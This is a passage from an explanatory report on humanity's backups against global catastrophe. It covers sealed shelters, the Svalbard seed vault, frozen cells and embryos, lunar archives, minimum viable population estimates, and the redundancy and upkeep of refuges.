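Florin, replying to Horn, doubts that such shelters would work for long. No cleanroom has shown perfect containment for years, and the joints between ducts and plastic could leak. Putting the filters and ducts inside the tent, with the fan at their inner end, deals with part of that objection, because a leaky joint will then draw in clean air from inside the tent, but only while the fan is running. Horn answers that he is aiming for a fair chance, as lifeboats do, and would count it a success if 70 per cent of the shelters worked. Florin rightly asks how long 70 per cent of them would work.

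Water could be dirtier than air, so Horn recommends wells into old aquifers that surface water takes more than a century to reach. Many homes would not have such a source. The waste system has to remove up to 50 litres a day without letting anything flow back. Stored food may lose vitamins, so residents would probably need to grow some plants.

Going outside is harder still. The best suit Horn found cuts exposure about 50,000-fold. At the concentration he uses for the filters, its wearer would breathe in a few hundred microbes an hour. Horn says a 7-log reduction might be enough for an hour outside, but the wearer would still breathe in about one microbe in that time. Meeting his own 1 per cent standard would require about a 9-log reduction. Going out would be reasonable only if the air became far cleaner, and nobody knows whether it would. Florin adds that scientists could hardly develop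 a remedy while sealed in suits with thick gloves.

When Horn published the design, he had no test of a complete shelter, only evidence for parts of it, such as the filters, and for the physics of air pressure. A cheap and useful first test would be to have people live in a few shelters for several months while engineers released harmless dust of the right size outside and looked for it inside. This would show whether the joints, the airlock and the residents held up, but not whether the filters reached 14-log, since almost no dust would get through to be counted.

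### Matching the form to the threat

| Form | Who is inside at the start | Warning it needs | How long it might last | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabited island or region | Its whole population and any visitors | Enough to close the border while outbreaks are still small | Years, or indefinitely if it can replace its imports | Silent spread, or loss of fuel and parts |
| Occupied refuge | About 150 residents | An alarm before a hidden disease has outlasted their stay | Decades, if its food and power systems work | Conflict, breakdowns or a searching enemy |
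| Submarine | The crew at sea | A message before the crew returns to port | Months now, perhaps a few years | Hunger, wear or very long contamination |
| Standby shelter | Nobody | Enough to confirm the threat, travel and enter uninfected | About a year in Horn's budget | Late entry, leaks or power failure |

For a pandemic, planners should start with islands and well-organised regions, which are already inhabited and can protect millions of people. An occupied refuge is worth considering for a disease that might get past every border. Standby shelters suit threats that people can see coming and can't carry in with them, such as fallout. They may also suit mirror bacteria if the bacteria would take months to spread, but nobody knows how fast that would happen.

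Different kinds of refuge can also support one another. A submarine can wait offshore while islanders check that their island is free of disease, and a bunker on the island can protect people from fallout during the first weeks. The refuges should not exchange crews or visitors until they have finished quarantine, or one infection could reach them all.

### False alarms and the decision to close

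A standby shelter needs a sensitive alarm, so many of its alarms will be false. If each alarm keeps people inside for 60 days and there are two a year, the shelter is in use for a third of the time. With six a year it is in use almost constantly, and planners might as well run an occupied refuge with a rota. People would stop going in long before alarms became that frequent. One compromise is to send in a small volunteer group at the first credible report and the rest only if the evidence gets stronger.

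The rules should make it easier to close a border or refuge than to reopen it. Closing a border by mistake disrupts some trade and annoys travellers, but officials can reverse it the next week, whereas opening a refuge too early may kill everyone inside. A government could let its chief health officer close the border or shelter for 14 days without further approval, and require ministers to confirm any extension. It also needs to decide beforehand how to handle citizens who are abroad, since they will ask to come home on the first day.

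Jebari suggests that a refuge's doors lock for a limited time after a signal such as a dramatic fall in the stock market, and that residents could then open them by majority vote. The lock would stop someone from rushing out to find their family. But the stock market is a poor trigger. American share prices fell by more than a fifth on a single day in October 1987 without any threat to humanity, while a stealth pandemic might not affect them at all. A better design would use reports from several independent laboratories as the trigger and include a manual override in case of fire.

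People will carry out these rules badly if they have never practised them. In a university statement, Boyd and Wilson recommend that New Zealand rehearse introducing border controls rapidly. A useful drill would start without notice on a holiday weekend and measure the hours until the last uncontrolled arrival. At a standby shelter, the organisers could call in everyone who has a place, count how many arrive within a day, and give one of them a card saying that they are infected. If that person reaches the sleeping area, the organisers know to fix the entry checks for infection first.

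## Storing seeds, cells and records for survivors or successors

Seeds, frozen cells and records cost far less to store than a refuge costs to run, because a refuge has to keep its residents fed, healthy and willing to stay. But they are useless until someone plants the seeds, thaws the cells or reads the records.

| What people store | How they keep it | What a restart needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Dry, at about −18°C | Farmers, land, and food until the harvest |
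| Animal cells | At about −196°C | A laboratory and a living female of a related species |
| Human embryos | At about −196°C | A woman to carry them, or an artificial womb that nobody has yet shown to work |
| Records | Somewhere dry and stable | A reader who can find them, has the right equipment and knows the language |

### The seed vault on Svalbard

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened inside an Arctic mountain in 2008, stores duplicate seeds for genebanks, the institutes that preserve crop varieties. It held 1,401,285 samples in June, according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (Norway's Ministry of Agriculture and Food, 2026). *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples in October.

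Depositors pay nothing for storage. The Nordic Genetic Resource Center (NordGen) manages the deposits, and its *Annual Progress Report 2025* puts the cost of that work at 3.78 million Swedish kronor (about €350,000) in 2025, or roughly 25 cents a sample. The full cost is higher because this figure excludes the building and the genebanks' work of growing, drying and packing the seeds. Many poorly funded genebanks send seeds only when a donor helps.

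The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) has already rebuilt its collection from the vault. It kept its main genebank near Aleppo until the Syrian civil war made normal work there impossible. It withdrew 38,073 samples from the vault in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and about 24,000 in 2019, and used them to grow new collections in Lebanon and Morocco. It also sent fresh seed back, and had 124,658 samples in the vault by the end of 2025.

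This is good evidence that a stored backup can work, but ICARDA had lost only the use of a building. It still had its scientists, its funding and airlines to carry the boxes, and even so the withdrawals were spread over four years. News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026) notes that the seeds still belong to the depositors and that the vault can't distribute them. Survivors of a global catastrophe would probably ignore that rule, but they would still need a way to reach the vault, which is on an Arctic island.

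The vault also needs people to look after it. In October 2016, warm weather and heavy rain sent water into the entrance tunnel, where it froze. The water didn't reach the seeds, but Norway later built a watertight tunnel and moved equipment that gave off heat. If the site had been abandoned, nobody would have made those changes.

The permafrost around the seeds is only a few degrees below freezing, and machines provide the rest of the cooling needed to keep them at about −18°C. Polsat News' *Jedno z najważniejszych miejsc na świecie. "Arka Noego" znów się otwiera* (2026) mistakenly credits the permafrost with all of the cooling. If the power failed, the rooms would slowly warm to about −3°C. By an old rule of thumb, seeds last half as long for every 5°C of warming, so at that temperature they would last about an eighth as long. The rule comes from storage above freezing and may not hold here,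 but a power cut would probably shorten the seeds' lives instead of killing them at once.

Seeds eventually die even at −18°C, so NordGen wants more money spent on replacing old samples. In 2025 it finished setting up a 100-year experiment on 14 crops, with the first germination tests due in 2030. Survivors would also need to know what each box contains. NordGen keeps that information in an online database and has fitted boxes from 2008 to 2023 with film labels carrying the same data.

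A sample usually contains about 500 seeds, so the vault can't serve as a food reserve. If each wheat seed yields 30 new ones, a hectare takes 3.5 million seeds, and nobody eats any of the crop, one sample could sow about four hectares after three harvests, 3,500 after five and 3 million after seven. Starting with a thousand suitable samples would shorten the process by about two harvests. Farmers who had to switch crops at the start of a nuclear winter would therefore need tonnes of seed in ordinary warehouses. The vault is more useful for recovering lost varieties later, once people have enough to eat.

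### Animal cells in nitrogen and on the Moon

San Diego Zoo's "Frozen Zoo" keeps living cells from more than a thousand kinds of animal in liquid nitrogen, at −196°C. In 2020, scientists cloned a Przewalski's horse and a black-footed ferret from cells stored since the 1980s. Domestic animals, a horse and a ferret, carried the clones. If no female of a related species were left alive, the cells would be little more than a record of the animal's DNA.

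Liquid nitrogen boils away, so someone has to keep replacing it. For example, a tank that holds 500 litres and loses 10 a day runs dry in 50 days. A small plant might use 10 kilowatt-hours a day to replace that loss, about as much as a 400-watt appliance running all the time, but the supply must not stop for long. In December 2023, tanks at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm that could last four days without fresh nitrogen went without it for five, and researchers lost samples that had taken years to collect.

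A store on the Moon might stay cold without liquid nitrogen or electricity. In 2024, a team led by Mary Hagedorn, a marine biologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed keeping animal skin cells near the lunar south pole, in craters that never get sunlight and stay below −196°C. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives a temperature of about −184°C for Shackleton crater, which is slightly too warm, but about −238°C for some other southern craters.

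Using the cells would take a working space programme to fetch them, as well as the laboratory and the surrogate mothers. The store could therefore help a rich civilisation that had lost many species, but not survivors who were short of diesel.

### Frozen embryos and robot guardians

Babies have been born from embryos stored for more than 30 years. In an article for Next Nature, Matthew Edwards proposes using frozen embryos to carry humanity through a mass extinction that no adult survives. Deep bunkers would hold them for up to a century, as long as refrigeration and energy lasted. For longer waits, spacecraft would orbit Mars, mostly switched off, and use the cold of space to keep the embryos frozen. Once the Earth had recovered, the spacecraft would land plants, then animals, and probably human embryos last. Artificial wombs would carry the embryos to term, and androids would raise the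 children.

| Step | What people have shown | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Store the embryos | Healthy births after about 30 years | Survival for thousands of years |
| Bring them to birth | Artificial wombs that support premature lambs for weeks; mouse embryos that grow for days outside the body | A mammal grown from early embryo to birth without a mother |
| Raise the children | Nothing comparable | Machines that can care for infants with no adult to help |
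| Keep the equipment working | Spacecraft that have run for over 45 years | Machines that work again after thousands of years |
| Restore farms and wildlife | Farm machines that people supervise and repair | A farm that runs unattended on a damaged planet |

Edwards thinks embryos could in theory last for thousands or even millions of years. He points out that scientists have revived microscopic animals called rotifers after 24,000 years frozen, and bacteria after 100 million years in deep-sea deposits. Neither case is strong evidence that human embryos could last that long, because those rotifers survive freezing naturally and the bacteria were never frozen.

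Cold also doesn't stop radiation. On its way to Mars, NASA's Curiosity rover measured about half a milligray a day. At that rate, an embryo would absorb about 180 gray in a thousand years, and it couldn't repair the damage while frozen. About 5 gray, received at once, usually kills an adult. Mars would block some of the radiation, and thick shielding would block more but make the spacecraft much heavier.

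The robot guardians are the weakest part of the plan. Edwards expects rapid progress in AI to provide them, but nobody could ethically test the whole scheme, because that would mean leaving babies alone with machines for years. Partial success could also be worse than complete failure, because if the wombs worked and the guardians didn't, children would be born and then die.

Edwards also suggests a more modest use of embryos, to replace some of the adults in a bunker or orbiting refuge. He would again rely on artificial wombs, but willing women in the refuge could carry the embryos instead, which would require no new invention. The embryos would give a small group much more genetic diversity than its own members could. The group would still need enough adults to raise the children and run the refuge.

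### Records and their readers

Survivors can use a printed manual at once if they know the language. Denser storage often needs a working machine to read it. In 1986, the BBC recorded a survey of British life on laser discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. Within about 15 years, hardly any working machines could read the discs, though people can still read the original book. If an archive is encrypted, its password has to survive too.

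Records that can be read without a drive take up far more space, as Turchin and Denkenberger's review of storage methods shows. An M-disc, a durable kind of Blu-ray disc, weighs about 20 grams, holds 100 gigabytes and, according to its makers, should last 1,000 years, but it is useless without a drive. Memory of Mankind, a project in a salt mine, can fit 5 million characters of tiny text on a ceramic plate a millimetre thick. Storing 100 gigabytes of text this way would take 20,000 plates, which would form a stack 20 metres high. A compromise is to put the most urgent instructions on plates, along with directions for building a machine to read the rest.

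The language of a record may also disappear. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for about 1,400 years, until scholars deciphered them using the Rosetta Stone, which has the same text in Greek. The modern Rosetta disk carries tens of thousands of pages of microscopic text, including many translations of one passage. A spiral of letters on the disk starts large and gradually shrinks, to show anyone who finds it that it contains writing and needs magnifying.

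An archive is useless if nobody knows it exists. As many people as possible should know where it is, unlike a refuge, which may benefit from secrecy. Memory of Mankind plans to distribute tokens with maps to its mine. This is a good idea for the next few centuries, because no single disaster is likely to destroy tokens spread across many countries.

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes keeping the record in a future settlement on the Moon, where settlers could maintain and upgrade the equipment so that it wouldn't have to last for millions of years. The first load would include 30 million books, 84.5 million journal articles, 540,000 films, a month of satellite pictures and genetic data for known species. The paper estimates the total at about 10.7 petabytes, or roughly 100,000 M-discs, with genetic data making up four-fifths of it.

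Lasers on Earth would then send updates, including a record of any disaster as it happened. Ezell and colleagues assume a rate of 622 megabits a second, which NASA reached in 2013, but only from the Moon to the Earth. The rate from the Earth to the Moon was only 20 megabits a second. A constant signal at that lower rate could still carry about 79 terabytes a year, nearly twice the 41 terabytes of new books, articles and films that they expect. The satellite pictures would need more than 100 times that capacity.

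The main obstacle is therefore the lack of a self-supporting settlement, not data. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would depend on such a settlement, and that is at least decades away. A copy in an occupied refuge on Earth would be useful much sooner, though it might be lost if a catastrophe destroyed the refuge.

### A message for the next intelligent species

Turchin and Denkenberger propose burying data and human DNA on the Moon in case a catastrophe leaves no humans alive. They hope that the next intelligent species to evolve on Earth would find them and recreate humanity, and they expect a wait of around 100 million years. Erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust would destroy most human records in that time, but the Moon's surface changes very slowly.

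Their estimate assumes that the catastrophe kills all humans but leaves other complex life, and that no later disaster wipes out the rest. They expect that most such catastrophes would also kill the other great apes, so intelligence would have to evolve again from more distantly related animals. A hundred million years is roughly enough time for something like a small early mammal to give rise to primates and then to a species like ours. They also cite an estimate that complex life will last another 600 million years before the changing Sun and falling carbon dioxide end it.

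Enough time doesn't guarantee another civilisation, though. Suppose that intelligence arises at random, after an average wait of *W* million years if life could continue indefinitely. The chance that it arises within 600 million years is

chance = 1 − e^(−600/*W*)

The chance of a second civilisation is 99.8 per cent if the average wait is 100 million years, 63 per cent if it is 600 million, and about 10 per cent if it is 6 billion. The Earth's history can't settle which average is right, because complex animals have produced one technological species in roughly 600 million years, and anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where this happened at least once. Turchin and Denkenberger leave out such selection effects because they lower the plan's chances without making it impossible. Their argument shows that the plan could work, but it gives no reason to think a second civilisation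 is likely.

Data on a small disk buried several metres under the Moon's surface would probably survive for 100 million years. A lander on the surface has only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping a hit for that long, because a one-kilogram meteorite should strike any given 10-metre square about once in 25 million years.

Living cells are much harder to preserve. By Turchin and Denkenberger's figures, 100 million years at −196°C causes no more chemical decay than a few seconds at body temperature. But ten degrees of warming speeds up the decay a hundredfold, so in Shackleton, one of the craters they recommend, the decay would equal about 10 to 30 minutes at body temperature. The potassium in tissue is also slightly radioactive, and cold doesn't reduce that radiation. Turchin and Denkenberger have little hope that the cells would stay alive, so the next species would have to make a human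 from damaged DNA and written instructions, without a human womb.

Survivors or successors would also have to find an archive on the Moon. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest marking the site with a pattern of artificial craters. The craters would have to be about 500 metres wide to be visible through a one-metre telescope on Earth, and making each one would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tonnes. One-tonne projectiles could make craters 5 to 10 metres wide, but probably nobody would notice those before sending spacecraft to the Moon, when a warning about dangerous technology might come too late.

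Finally, the finders would have to want humans back. Turchin and Denkenberger describe this as an "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never meet each do their part because they expect the other to. Humans would supply warnings and scientific data, and the next species would recreate humans in return. But that species would already have the data when it decided whether to recreate humans, and nobody would be left to reward or punish it. They admit that it might take the information and do nothing. They hope it would be grateful, and want the message to persuade its readers that humans are safe to revive, though readers who had just learned how humans destroyed themselves might not be convinced.

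### Would a non-human successor preserve what matters?

People could also try to build their successors. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine humanoid robots that learn the memories, habits and character of particular people and continue human society after extinction. An algorithm would help select the traits worth passing on, such as an aversion to harming others. They assume a slow threat, because a sudden one would leave only the few robots that people had already made.

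Whether such robots would preserve anything important depends on what made humans valuable. If humans were valuable for their intelligence and capacity for experience, as on Greaves's impartial view, an intelligent species descended from rats could adequately replace them, but robots that felt nothing could not. Turchin and Denkenberger come close to this view when they concede that recreating humans would add much less value if another civilisation already existed.

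Lavazza and Vilaça also value conscious and rational life, but they argue that robots without feelings could preserve part of what mattered. The robots could behave morally, continue human culture, and perhaps one day restart life and guide it towards conscious beings. The possibility of restarting life is the strongest of these reasons to value the robots, because it holds even if only experience matters. They would then be valuable for what they could bring back, as a seed vault is. The value of continuing a culture that nobody experiences is less clear.

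Other people may care about humanity in particular, much as they care about their own families without thinking them better than other families. For them, no other species could fully replace humans, however happy or clever it was. An objection by Murphy, which Lavazza and Vilaça discuss, gives this position some support. If people should continue humanity because of the benefits in human lives, the same reasoning could justify replacing humans with non-human descendants who had better lives. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has a reason to give human life some weight of its own. At the other extreme, some philosophers believe that suffering outweighs the value of any life, so they would not want any successor.

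Even people who agree that experience is what matters may not be able to tell whether a machine has any. One proposed test asks machines about ideas such as reincarnation and leaving one's body. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass it. Since those models learn from human writing, passing would be weak evidence that they feel anything. There would be less doubt about a newly evolved animal species, because many animals seem to feel pleasure and pain.

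These views lead to different archives. Someone who cares about conscious life of any kind should prioritize warnings that could help the next species survive, and should be wary of relying on machines as successors. Caring about humans in particular gives more reason to include DNA, embryos and recordings of how people raise their children.

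## Deciding how many backups to keep, and how ready

Planners can afford several copies of an archive or a seed collection, but refuges are expensive enough to limit how many they can build. On a fixed budget, they can build fewer refuges if each one houses a larger group or is occupied all the time.

### How many people one group needs

Published estimates of the minimum viable population for humans range from 22 people to 44,000. Most come from research on space travel, because a starship's crew, like the last people in a refuge, can't expect newcomers.

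Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest known planet outside the solar system and concluded that 98 people would be enough. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculated a minimum of 110 people from the labour needed to live on Mars without help. Cameron Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) recommends 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of only five generations, with 40,000 as the safe choice. Smith (2016), in *Genetics of Interstellar Migration*, says smaller groups might succeed but would be risky over several generations. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) gives Smith's minimum as 10,000.

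*Mars Colonization* cites Impey's estimate that a lasting colony needs at least 5,000 people. The figure of 22 comes from a model of a small Mars settlement, described in *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*. Hanson assumed 100 people, but the number might have to be many thousands if the survivors were scattered and couldn't reach one another.

| Source | People | Period | What the group has to do |
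|---|---|---|---|
| Model in *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* | 22 | 28 years | Keep at least 10 members, or recover quickly |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Keep having children without any inbreeding |
| Hanson | 100 (assumed) | Up to 20,000 years of recovery | Live close together and start again from hunting and gathering |
| Salotti | 110 | Long term | Do all the work that survival on Mars requires |
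| Impey, in *Mars Colonization* | 5,000 | Long term | Survive as a colony |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | About 150 years | Stay healthy and genetically diverse through a severe disaster |

### Why the estimates differ

The figure of 22 is low because the period is so short. Twenty-eight years is about one generation, so many of the founders could still be alive at the end. The other figures differ because the researchers mean different things by success. The length of the voyage doesn't explain those differences, since the 6,300-year voyage needs 98 people and the 150-year one needs thousands.

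#### Births and inbreeding

Marin and Beluffi's program follows each simulated person year by year and pairs people at random. A voyage fails if everyone dies, and in the main runs relatives may not have children together. The program ran 100 voyages for each starting crew size. With fewer than about 30 people, the chance of success could fall to zero. About half of the voyages succeeded with 50 people, 94 to 98 per cent with 68, and all of them with 98. Success in all 100 runs doesn't rule out some risk of failure, because a true failure rate of 3 per cent would still produce that result about 5 per cent of the time.

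The rules about children mattered as much as the number of people. When the program allowed women a fixed average of two children, between the ages of 35 and 40, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years. In the successful voyages, women could have children between the ages of 32 and 40. They had three on average until the ship was 90 per cent full, then stopped. A large refuge with a bad family policy could do worse than a small one with a flexible policy.

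The ban on inbreeding is strict, and survivors would probably accept marriage between cousins if the alternative was extinction. When Marin and Beluffi allowed moderate inbreeding, simulated ships with 60 founders arrived without trouble. But the program leaves out harmful mutations and *genetic drift*, the random loss of gene variants in a small population, so Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit.

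#### Genetic diversity

A standard formula shows how much drift matters. If *N* is the effective population, roughly the number of people who pass on their genes, the share of genetic diversity left after *t* generations is

share left = (1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*

| Effective population | After 5 generations (150 years) | After 210 generations (6,300 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 12% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 81% |
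| 23,400 | 99.99% | 99.6% |

The last row shows the effective population for Smith's safe figure of 40,000 people. Marin and Beluffi's ship never holds many more than 450 people, so its crew would lose at least a fifth of their genetic diversity on the way. But drift alone can't justify tens of thousands of people over five generations, because even 50 would keep 95 per cent of their diversity. Smith also allows for inbreeding, changes in the population's age structure and at least one severe catastrophe during the voyage.

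People who leave a refuge can increase their numbers, unlike a starship's crew. If an effective population of 75 doubles every generation, each generation loses half as much genetic diversity as the one before, and the total loss is about 1.3 per cent. Doubling takes about four surviving children per couple, which may be more than a damaged planet can feed. Still, the calculation suggests that population estimates for starships are too high for a refuge that people can leave within a few years.

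#### Labour and skills

Salotti compares the hours of work each person must do with the hours available. In a larger group, people can share tools and specialise, so each person has less to do. Salotti allows 2,740 hours a year per person, averaged over everyone, and assumes that a quarter of the people can't work. The others would therefore work about 70 hours a week, including cooking, childcare and social activities.

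The model divides the hours for each activity by *n*^*α*, where *n* is the number of people and *α* measures how easily they can share the work. If one value of *α* applied to everything, and *R* were the hours a person living alone would need, the minimum group would be

*n* = (*R* ÷ 2,740)^(1/*α*)

With *α* = 0.5 (an invented value), 10 per cent more work raises the minimum from 110 to 133, and doubling the work raises it to 440. Salotti calls the result a rough estimate, and this sensitivity is a good reason to treat it as one.

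Survivors on Earth would have air and gravity, so they could manage with less equipment than settlers on Mars, but they would have to live more simply. Hanson thinks 100 people couldn't support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He suggests including real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge, along with the tools they use.

#### Accidents

If half of a group of 98 died in the first year, the remaining 49 would have only about an even chance of lasting, according to Marin and Beluffi's results. The simulations include a disaster that kills 30 per cent of the crew, but only in year 2500, long after any surviving crew has filled the ship. They don't include an early disaster, which would be much more dangerous.

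Engineers handle this kind of uncertainty with a *safety factor*. Jebari's example is a bridge that could carry 100 tonnes but is open only to loads of 50 or even 10. A safety factor of two would mean about 200 people in each refuge, so that enough would remain if half died. That seems a reasonable figure for a group that can come out within years and grow. A group that has to stay isolated for many generations, or keep modern industry going, would need thousands.

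Reducing the number needed is worth trying. In Hanson's power-law model, halving it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by about 25 per cent. Hanson suggests storing sperm for this purpose, and Jebari suggests storing fertilised eggs.

### Dividing a fixed number of people

Suppose there are 204 people, and each site has a 50 per cent (an invented figure) chance of escaping the catastrophe. If a site escapes, its group's chance of lasting is roughly the success rate in Marin and Beluffi's simulations.

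| Groups | People in each | Chance that a group lasts if its site escapes | Chance that at least one group lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | About 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 102 | About 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 68 | 96% | 86% |
| 4 | 51 | About 50% | 68% |
| 8 | 25 or 26 | About 0% | About 0% |

Splitting the people helps until the groups become too small to last. Three groups do best here if the simulations are right that a group of 68 can last. If the true minimum were 150, only the undivided group could last. A planner who thought these two possibilities equally likely would put the chance of survival at 43 per cent with three groups and 50 per cent with one. Uncertainty about the minimum is a reason to build fewer, larger refuges.

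Smaller groups could be enough if they joined up afterwards. Centauri Dreams imagines a fleet of five ships with 2,000 people each, which together would meet Smith's minimum of 10,000 if people could move between ships. But the forum post *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* raises the possibility that survivors on Earth would avoid one another for fear of disease, and so stay below the minimum viable population. It tentatively concludes that this is fairly unlikely to cause extinction. Planners could reduce this risk by giving every refuge the same meeting place, radio schedule and quarantine rules.

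### How much each extra backup adds

If each backup has a probability *q* of surviving, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* backups survives is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Common-cause failures break that independence. If the chance of one that disables every backup is *r*, the result becomes

(1 − *r*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*)

| Backups, each with *q* = 0.5 | All independent | With a 30% chance of common-cause failure |
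|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% |
| 3 | 88% | 61% |
| 4 | 94% | 66% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never above 70% |

Each extra backup raises the chance that at least one will work by half as much as the previous one did. With two backups, cutting the risk of a common-cause failure from 30 to 15 per cent raises the chance that at least one will work to 64 per cent, slightly more than adding a third backup would.

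Turyshev lists pathogens, software, command systems and conflict as things that could make separate populations fail together. Refuges on Earth might also share a filter supplier, an alarm or a government department that funds them. Distance doesn't help with any of these, so Turyshev wants separate reserves and separate ways of replacing equipment, as well as separate places.

Jebari recommends making the barriers as different from one another as possible, as in a medieval fortress, where an enemy who crossed the moat still had to climb the wall while soldiers poured boiling oil from the top. Turchin and Green similarly argue that the large number and varied conditions of islands raise the chance that one will protect people. But refuges with different designs can't share spare parts, and their builders can't learn as much from one another's mistakes.

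### Copies inside a single shelter

Planners can also put the copies inside one shelter. Salotti (2023), in *Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction*, considers a comet about 100 kilometres wide that would heat the whole surface of the Earth above 100°C. The chance of extinction from such an impact is about two in a trillion over the next century, so the case is useful mainly as an extreme test of design. Salotti sorts the possible shelters into three classes:

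- Class A shelters rely on stored supplies for two or three years.
- Class B shelters can produce what their residents need, but with little margin.
- Class C shelters can produce three times what they need, and their residents have three times the working hours they need.

The labour requirement is especially hard to meet. With *α* = 0.5 in the simplified formula above, tripling the required hours raises the minimum from 110 people to 990. Salotti warns that the calculated minimum might even be an underground city of a million people, which nobody could dig in the few years after astronomers spotted the comet.

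Suppose (with invented figures) that a shelter depends on ten systems, each with a 95 per cent chance of lasting. All ten last in only 60 per cent of cases. A planner could build three ordinary shelters, or one with three copies of every system:

| Plan | If only equipment can fail | If each site also has a 10% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary shelters | 94% | 90% |
| One shelter with every system tripled | 99.9% | 90% |

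Tripling the systems in one shelter protects better against breakdowns than spreading them across separate shelters, because a spare pump can replace any broken one at the same site but not one at another. However, one flood or bomb can destroy all the copies in a single shelter, so in this example separate sites become the better choice once the chance of losing a site exceeds about 10 per cent.

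### Hot, warm and cold standby

Reliability engineers classify a spare system by how much of it is running. In *hot standby*, it runs all the time and can take over at once. In *warm standby*, part of it is running and the rest needs a short time to start. In *cold standby*, it stays off until someone needs it.

| Level | Equivalent refuge | Main upkeep | How people find faults |
|---|---|---|---|
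| Hot | An occupied refuge | Wages, food, power and changes of crew | Residents notice them |
| Warm | A shelter with caretakers and working air and power | Caretakers, fuel, fresh supplies and drills | Caretakers and drills |
| Cold | A locked shelter | Inspections and replacement of expired supplies | Tests only |

Equipment in cold standby wears less, but it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a shelter needs ten machines, each of which fails once every ten years on average, and that every test finds and repairs all the faults. If *τ* is the number of years between tests, the ten machines together have one failure a year on average, and the chance that all of them work on a random day is

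(1 − e^(−*τ*)) ÷ *τ*

| Time between tests | Chance that all ten machines work |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% |
| 6 months | 79% |
| 1 year | 63% |
| 5 years | 20% |

A locked shelter that inspectors visit every five years is likely to fail when people need it. Monthly tests cost more in wages but may add more protection than another shelter.

Few published estimates give both the building cost and the upkeep. Jebari's submarine comparison, for example, gives only a purchase price. Jebari also scaled up an estimate for a four-person Moon base, which would cost $35 billion to build and $7.35 billion a year to run, or 21 per cent of the building cost. California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and medical supplies in the 2000s, and later saved up to $5.8 million a year, less than 3 per cent of that spending, by no longer maintaining them. Over 50 years at those rates, upkeep would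 make up most of the total cost in both cases, about 91 per cent for the Moon base and about 59 per cent for California's equipment.

### What happens to upkeep in quiet years

California began stockpiling medical equipment in 2006, when officials feared an influenza pandemic. The state acquired three 200-bed mobile hospitals, about 50 million respirators and 2,400 ventilators. It stopped funding their upkeep in 2011 during a budget crisis, and most of it was gone or out of date when COVID-19 arrived nine years later. Ontario bought about 55 million respirators after the SARS outbreak, but the province's auditors found that more than 80 per cent of its emergency supplies had expired by 2017. The US federal stockpile gave out tens of millions of respirators in the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them.

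Infrequent drills cause similar trouble. In the 1970s, the Swiss city of Lucerne built a shelter for 20,000 people in a pair of road tunnels. In the shelter's only large exercise, in 1987, workers struggled to set up the beds in time, and one of the blast doors would not close properly. The city later reduced the shelter's capacity to 2,000.

Journalists and auditors picked cases like these because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often upkeep fails. Some backups have been maintained for decades. The United States has kept missile submarines on patrol since 1960, but it does so to deter an attack every day. A backup is probably safer from cuts if people also use it in ordinary years.

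Cuts are tempting because they do little visible harm at first. Turyshev describes a stock of working equipment, *K*, with the equation

d*K*/d*t* = *P* − *δK*

where *P* is the equipment added each year and *δ* is the share that wears out. If equipment lasts about ten years, as Salotti assumes for modern tools, *δ* is about 0.1. A year after the government stops all replacements, 90 per cent of the stock still works. After ten years, only 37 per cent does. If the government halves the replacements instead, 68 per cent works after ten years, and the stock eventually settles at half its original size.

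A government can protect upkeep by paying for it in advance. At a return of 2 per cent above inflation, a fund would need $290 million to provide $5.8 million a year indefinitely. That is more than California's equipment may have cost, which might discourage some governments, but they would know the full price before they bought anything. A later government could still spend the fund on something else, so its legal protection matters as much as its size.

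### One budget, three plans

All the figures in this example are invented. A government has 1,000 units of money to spend on backups over 50 years. An occupied refuge costs 500 units and a standby shelter costs 150, including upkeep. The probabilities apply once the backups are ready.

Suppose a group that survives the catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance of carrying on afterwards. Residents of an occupied refuge survive in 90 per cent of cases, so the refuge's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A standby shelter works in 80 per cent of cases with usable warning and 5 per cent without it, so its chance of success is 0.48 or 0.03 respectively. The 80 per cent has to cover broken equipment, late arrivals and infection brought in by people entering. It may be generous, because in the earlier example the equipment alone had only a 79 per cent chance of working when tested every six months.

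The government could buy two occupied refuges, six standby shelters, or one occupied refuge and three shelters. Treating the backups as independent once the alarm has or hasn't come, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

| Chance of usable warning | Two occupied refuges | One occupied refuge and three shelters | Six shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 58% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% | 76% | 57% |
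| 75% | 79% | 85% | 78% |
| 100% | 79% | 94% | 98% |

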